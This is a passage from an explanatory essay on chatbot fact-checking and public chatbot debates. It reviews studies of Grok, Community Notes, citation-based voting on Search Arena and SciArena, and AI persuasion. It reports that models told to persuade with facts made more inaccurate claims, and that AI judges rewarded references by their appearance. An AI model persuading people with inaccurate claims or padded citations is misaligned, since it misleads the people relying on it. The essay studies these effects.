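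The version of the chatbot matters too. Versions of Grok that developers use through a direct connection (an API) agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Wack and Warren cite a revision of the study from September 2026, with 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3%. A screenshot labelled "Grok" doesn't show which version produced the answer.

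Fast-moving events are harder to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts on posts about the war, when false footage was spreading and few reliable reports existed. Historical questions rarely have this problem, although a newly released document might create a similar one.

The public also decides what the chatbots check. Renault and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and that both chatbots more often rated those posts inaccurate. A count of Grok's "false" verdicts therefore depends partly on which posts people chose to question. Some requests also aren't sincere questions. Wack and Warren used a model to classify their 47,899 queries, and it labelled 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question.

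### When readers know who made the chatbot

Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States to find out whether a chatbot's name also affects how people respond to its fact-checks. Reading a chatbot's fact-check changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But their responses divided along party lines when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, which didn't happen when they knew it came from Perplexity.

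This seems to conflict with *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, in which chatbots reduced trust in false headlines whether or not people thought the chatbot shared their politics. The results may differ because a chatbot in an experiment has no history, whereas people already knew Grok for its famous owner, its public controversies and the supporters who praise its politics. Perplexity has much less of a political reputation, which would explain why its name made no difference.

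If a chatbot has often been wrong about treaties, a reader has good reason, and not just prejudice, to doubt its next answer about one. A sourced debate should make that record matter less, because the line in the telegraph register is the same whether Grok or Claude quotes it. But this works only for readers who look at the register. For other readers, the debater's name is one of the few things they can judge by.

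### Grok's replies and crowd-written notes

X also has a fact-checking system run by its users, called Community Notes. A contributor writes a short note about a post, and others rate whether it is helpful. The note appears under the post only if contributors who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful, so a large majority from one political camp is not enough.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) compared the two systems using 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. Grok usually replied within three minutes of a request, while the first helpful note typically appeared 21 hours after the original post. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually received a helpful note, somebody had asked Grok first.

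The median reply, however, had 44 views and no likes, so most of Grok's replies on X reach only the person who asked and a few others. Of the users in the sample, 76.8% asked Grok only one question. The answers that reach a large audience are those that someone with many followers chooses to repost, and that person may have tried several questions before finding an answer worth sharing.

Grok and Community Notes mostly covered different posts. Only 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about received any note, and contributors rated only 18.8% of those notes helpful. Wack and Warren looked only at requests for verification and found more overlap. Of the 29,294 posts they studied, 15.6% had a note of some kind, but X displayed a note on only 3.3% of the posts.

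Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes. The publication Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's arrival to project participation in Community Notes without it. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection in the three months after Grok arrived. Three months is a short basis for a projection, and other changes on X could have contributed to the drop. Bobek and colleagues found that the number of questions to Grok on individual posts did not predict whether a helpful note would follow.

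Contributors can also write a note confirming that a post is accurate, but X's rules prevent it from appearing under the post. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 such notes in their sample, none of which readers saw. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true when it gave a clear verdict, so if it was right, about half of the doubts were misplaced. If the debater arguing for "yes" posted a genuine page from the telegraph register and opponents called it a forgery, a crowd working under these rules could flag the page as misleading but could not publicly confirm that it was genuine.

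Grok's answers often give readers little to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence at all. A public debate that required citations would at least give readers more to check.

AI systems can also write the notes themselves. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a field test in which a language model wrote notes that competed with human ones. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* reports that the model wrote 1,614 notes in three months, while people wrote 1,332 about the same posts. Contributors across the political spectrum rated the model's notes more positively than the human ones. AI-written corrections can therefore win approval from people who usually disagree, even though Grok's name divided people in the survey experiment. The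 ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was accurate.

### Whether citations win votes

Hiding the companies' names lets researchers see how people respond to the answers themselves. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this on a public website. A visitor asked a question, two anonymous models searched the web and answered with citations, and the visitor could vote for the better answer. In seven weeks the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes.

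The researchers then estimated how each feature of an answer affected its chance of winning. For two answers from equally strong models that differ in only one feature, the estimate works like this:

*chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βd))*

Here *d* is how much more of the feature one answer has than the other, on a scale that makes features comparable, and *β* is the feature's coefficient. A coefficient of 0 means the feature makes no difference. With a coefficient of 0.29, an answer with one more unit of the feature has a 57% chance of winning.

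For each citation in about 800 conversations, a model checked whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, which correspond to winning chances of 56.7% and 57.2%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect on votes.

Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers, they found that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. A debater who cited an archive catalogue might lose votes for similar reasons, even if the catalogue were the best source available.

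These are correlations, and they may exaggerate how much an irrelevant citation helps. An answer with many citations often makes many claims, and voters may have liked the extra detail and ignored the citations. They also preferred longer answers. But irrelevant and contradicting citations did not reduce an answer's votes, which suggests that voters were not opening the sources and marking answers down for bad ones.

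### Why researchers voted differently

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar contest for questions about scientific literature. Its voters included 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and first took an hour of training. The table compares the coefficients from the two sites.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
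| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (together with contradicting ones) |
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers who judged answers on SciArena rewarded citations that supported the text and penalised those that didn't. The number of citations hardly mattered to them. An answer one unit ahead in bad citations had a 46% chance of winning on SciArena, while an answer one unit ahead in irrelevant citations had a 57% chance on Search Arena.

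Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined 12,249 of the SciArena votes more closely. They measured how varied an answer's citations were with the Shannon index:

*diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of citations that go to source *i*. If a harbour answer cites the register, the log, the memoir and a newspaper once each, its diversity is 2. If it cites the memoir three times and the register once, its diversity is 0.81.

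An answer with more varied citations (by one standard deviation, a typical amount) was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, and one with more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. The second result seems to contradict the small positive coefficient in the table, probably because Hou and colleagues compared answers with similar citation variety, length and content. Among such answers, extra citations mostly repeat sources already cited.

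The same preferences appeared in a second, much smaller set of 169 votes by researchers. Greater diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and a higher total lowered it by 6.5. Citations that didn't match the answer's reference list, such as a numbered citation with no entry, lowered it by another 10.1 points.

Several things could explain why the two groups of voters differed. The researchers voted on subjects they knew, so they could often tell that a paper was irrelevant without opening it. They also had access to the cited sources and training in evaluating the answers. On SciArena, both models worked from the same 30 retrieved passages, and the site removed decorative formatting, so voters had fewer distractions. Search Arena's visitors asked about everything from recommendations to creative writing, and only 19.3% of their prompts were simple factual questions.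 For many of the other prompts, a loosely related link might have been useful.

Access to the sources is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Search Arena's citations also pointed to web pages. The votes also don't show how many researchers opened a paper. To test whether the problem is the effort of checking or a lack of expertise, an experimenter could show the same harbour answers to historians and the general public, and give half of each group the relevant page next to every citation. If members of the public who were given the pages penalised irrelevant citations, the problem would be effort rather than expertise.

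Even the researchers' preferences would be an imperfect guide for historical questions. An answer that cites a memoir and three newspapers once each gets the maximum diversity score for four citations, even if the newspapers only repeat the memoir.

Replacing the public with AI judges wouldn't solve the problem either. The best model Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, picked the same winner as the researchers 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hou and colleagues found that four open-weight judges did not penalise mismatched citations the way people did. Swapping the web addresses in a reference list, so that each title led to the wrong page, reduced the judges' preference for an answer by only 2 to 4 points. Scrambling the words in the titles reduced it much more. These judges couldn't open the pages, so they were reacting to how the references looked.

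### More claims, less accuracy

Citations can make an argument look well informed, and so can a large number of specific claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person discussed a political issue with one of 19 models for up to ten turns and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. In the main groups, the model tried to persuade them.

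The researchers gave the models eight different strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

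The facts became less reliable as the models used more of them. Another model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The table shows the percentage of accurate claims for the most persuasive models.

| Model | Told to use facts and evidence | Other strategies |
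|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. People apparently responded to the quantity of information and couldn't tell which parts were wrong.

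The participants heard only one side, as judges do in consultancy. In a debate, an opponent could object, but refuting every false claim would be difficult. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. At the accuracy rates in the table, the opponent would have roughly ten false claims to refute instead of about two. If each refutation takes 50 words, the opponent needs 500 words before making any argument of its own. Debates with short turns prevent this by limiting how many claims each side can make.

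The experiments measured opinions on political issues, not beliefs about past events, and the models didn't have to cite anything. A citation rule might make the claims more accurate, although the Search Arena votes suggest that the audience wouldn't enforce it. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, their opinions still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect, and a correction would be unlikely to reach them by then.

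### What a public vote on a debate measures

The result of a simple vote on a debate between named chatbots depends partly on who votes. Suppose 1,000 people vote on the harbour debate, 700 of them admirers of Grok and 300 admirers of Claude, and 80% of each group votes for its favourite regardless of the arguments. Grok then receives 560 votes from its own admirers and 60 from Claude's, and wins with 62%. If the same debate, with the same telegram, reached an audience with the opposite mix, Grok would lose with 38%.

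The organisers could hide the names until the vote is over, as the public debate tool described earlier does. They could also show half the audience the same arguments with the names swapped. If the swap changed the winner, the names had decided the vote. Neither step would stop the audience from preferring the longer speech or the one with more citations.

Asking people to vote before and after the debate, as that tool also does, would show which debater changed more minds. Based on the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, this could be the debater that made more claims and more errors.

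Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree, as Community Notes does, would make it harder for one company's admirers to decide the result. This requirement fails when both camps make the same mistake, such as assuming that the telegraph office and the ship used the same clock.

None of these votes shows how often the audience is right, and organisers could find out only by including some questions with known answers. If an audience picked the true side in 16 of 20 such debates, its verdict on the harbour master would deserve some attention, but 10 of 20 would be no better than guessing. The organisers could also ask voters which sources they had opened and report those votes separately. If a side won 62% of all votes but only 35% among people who had read the register, that gap would be a good reason to check the register.
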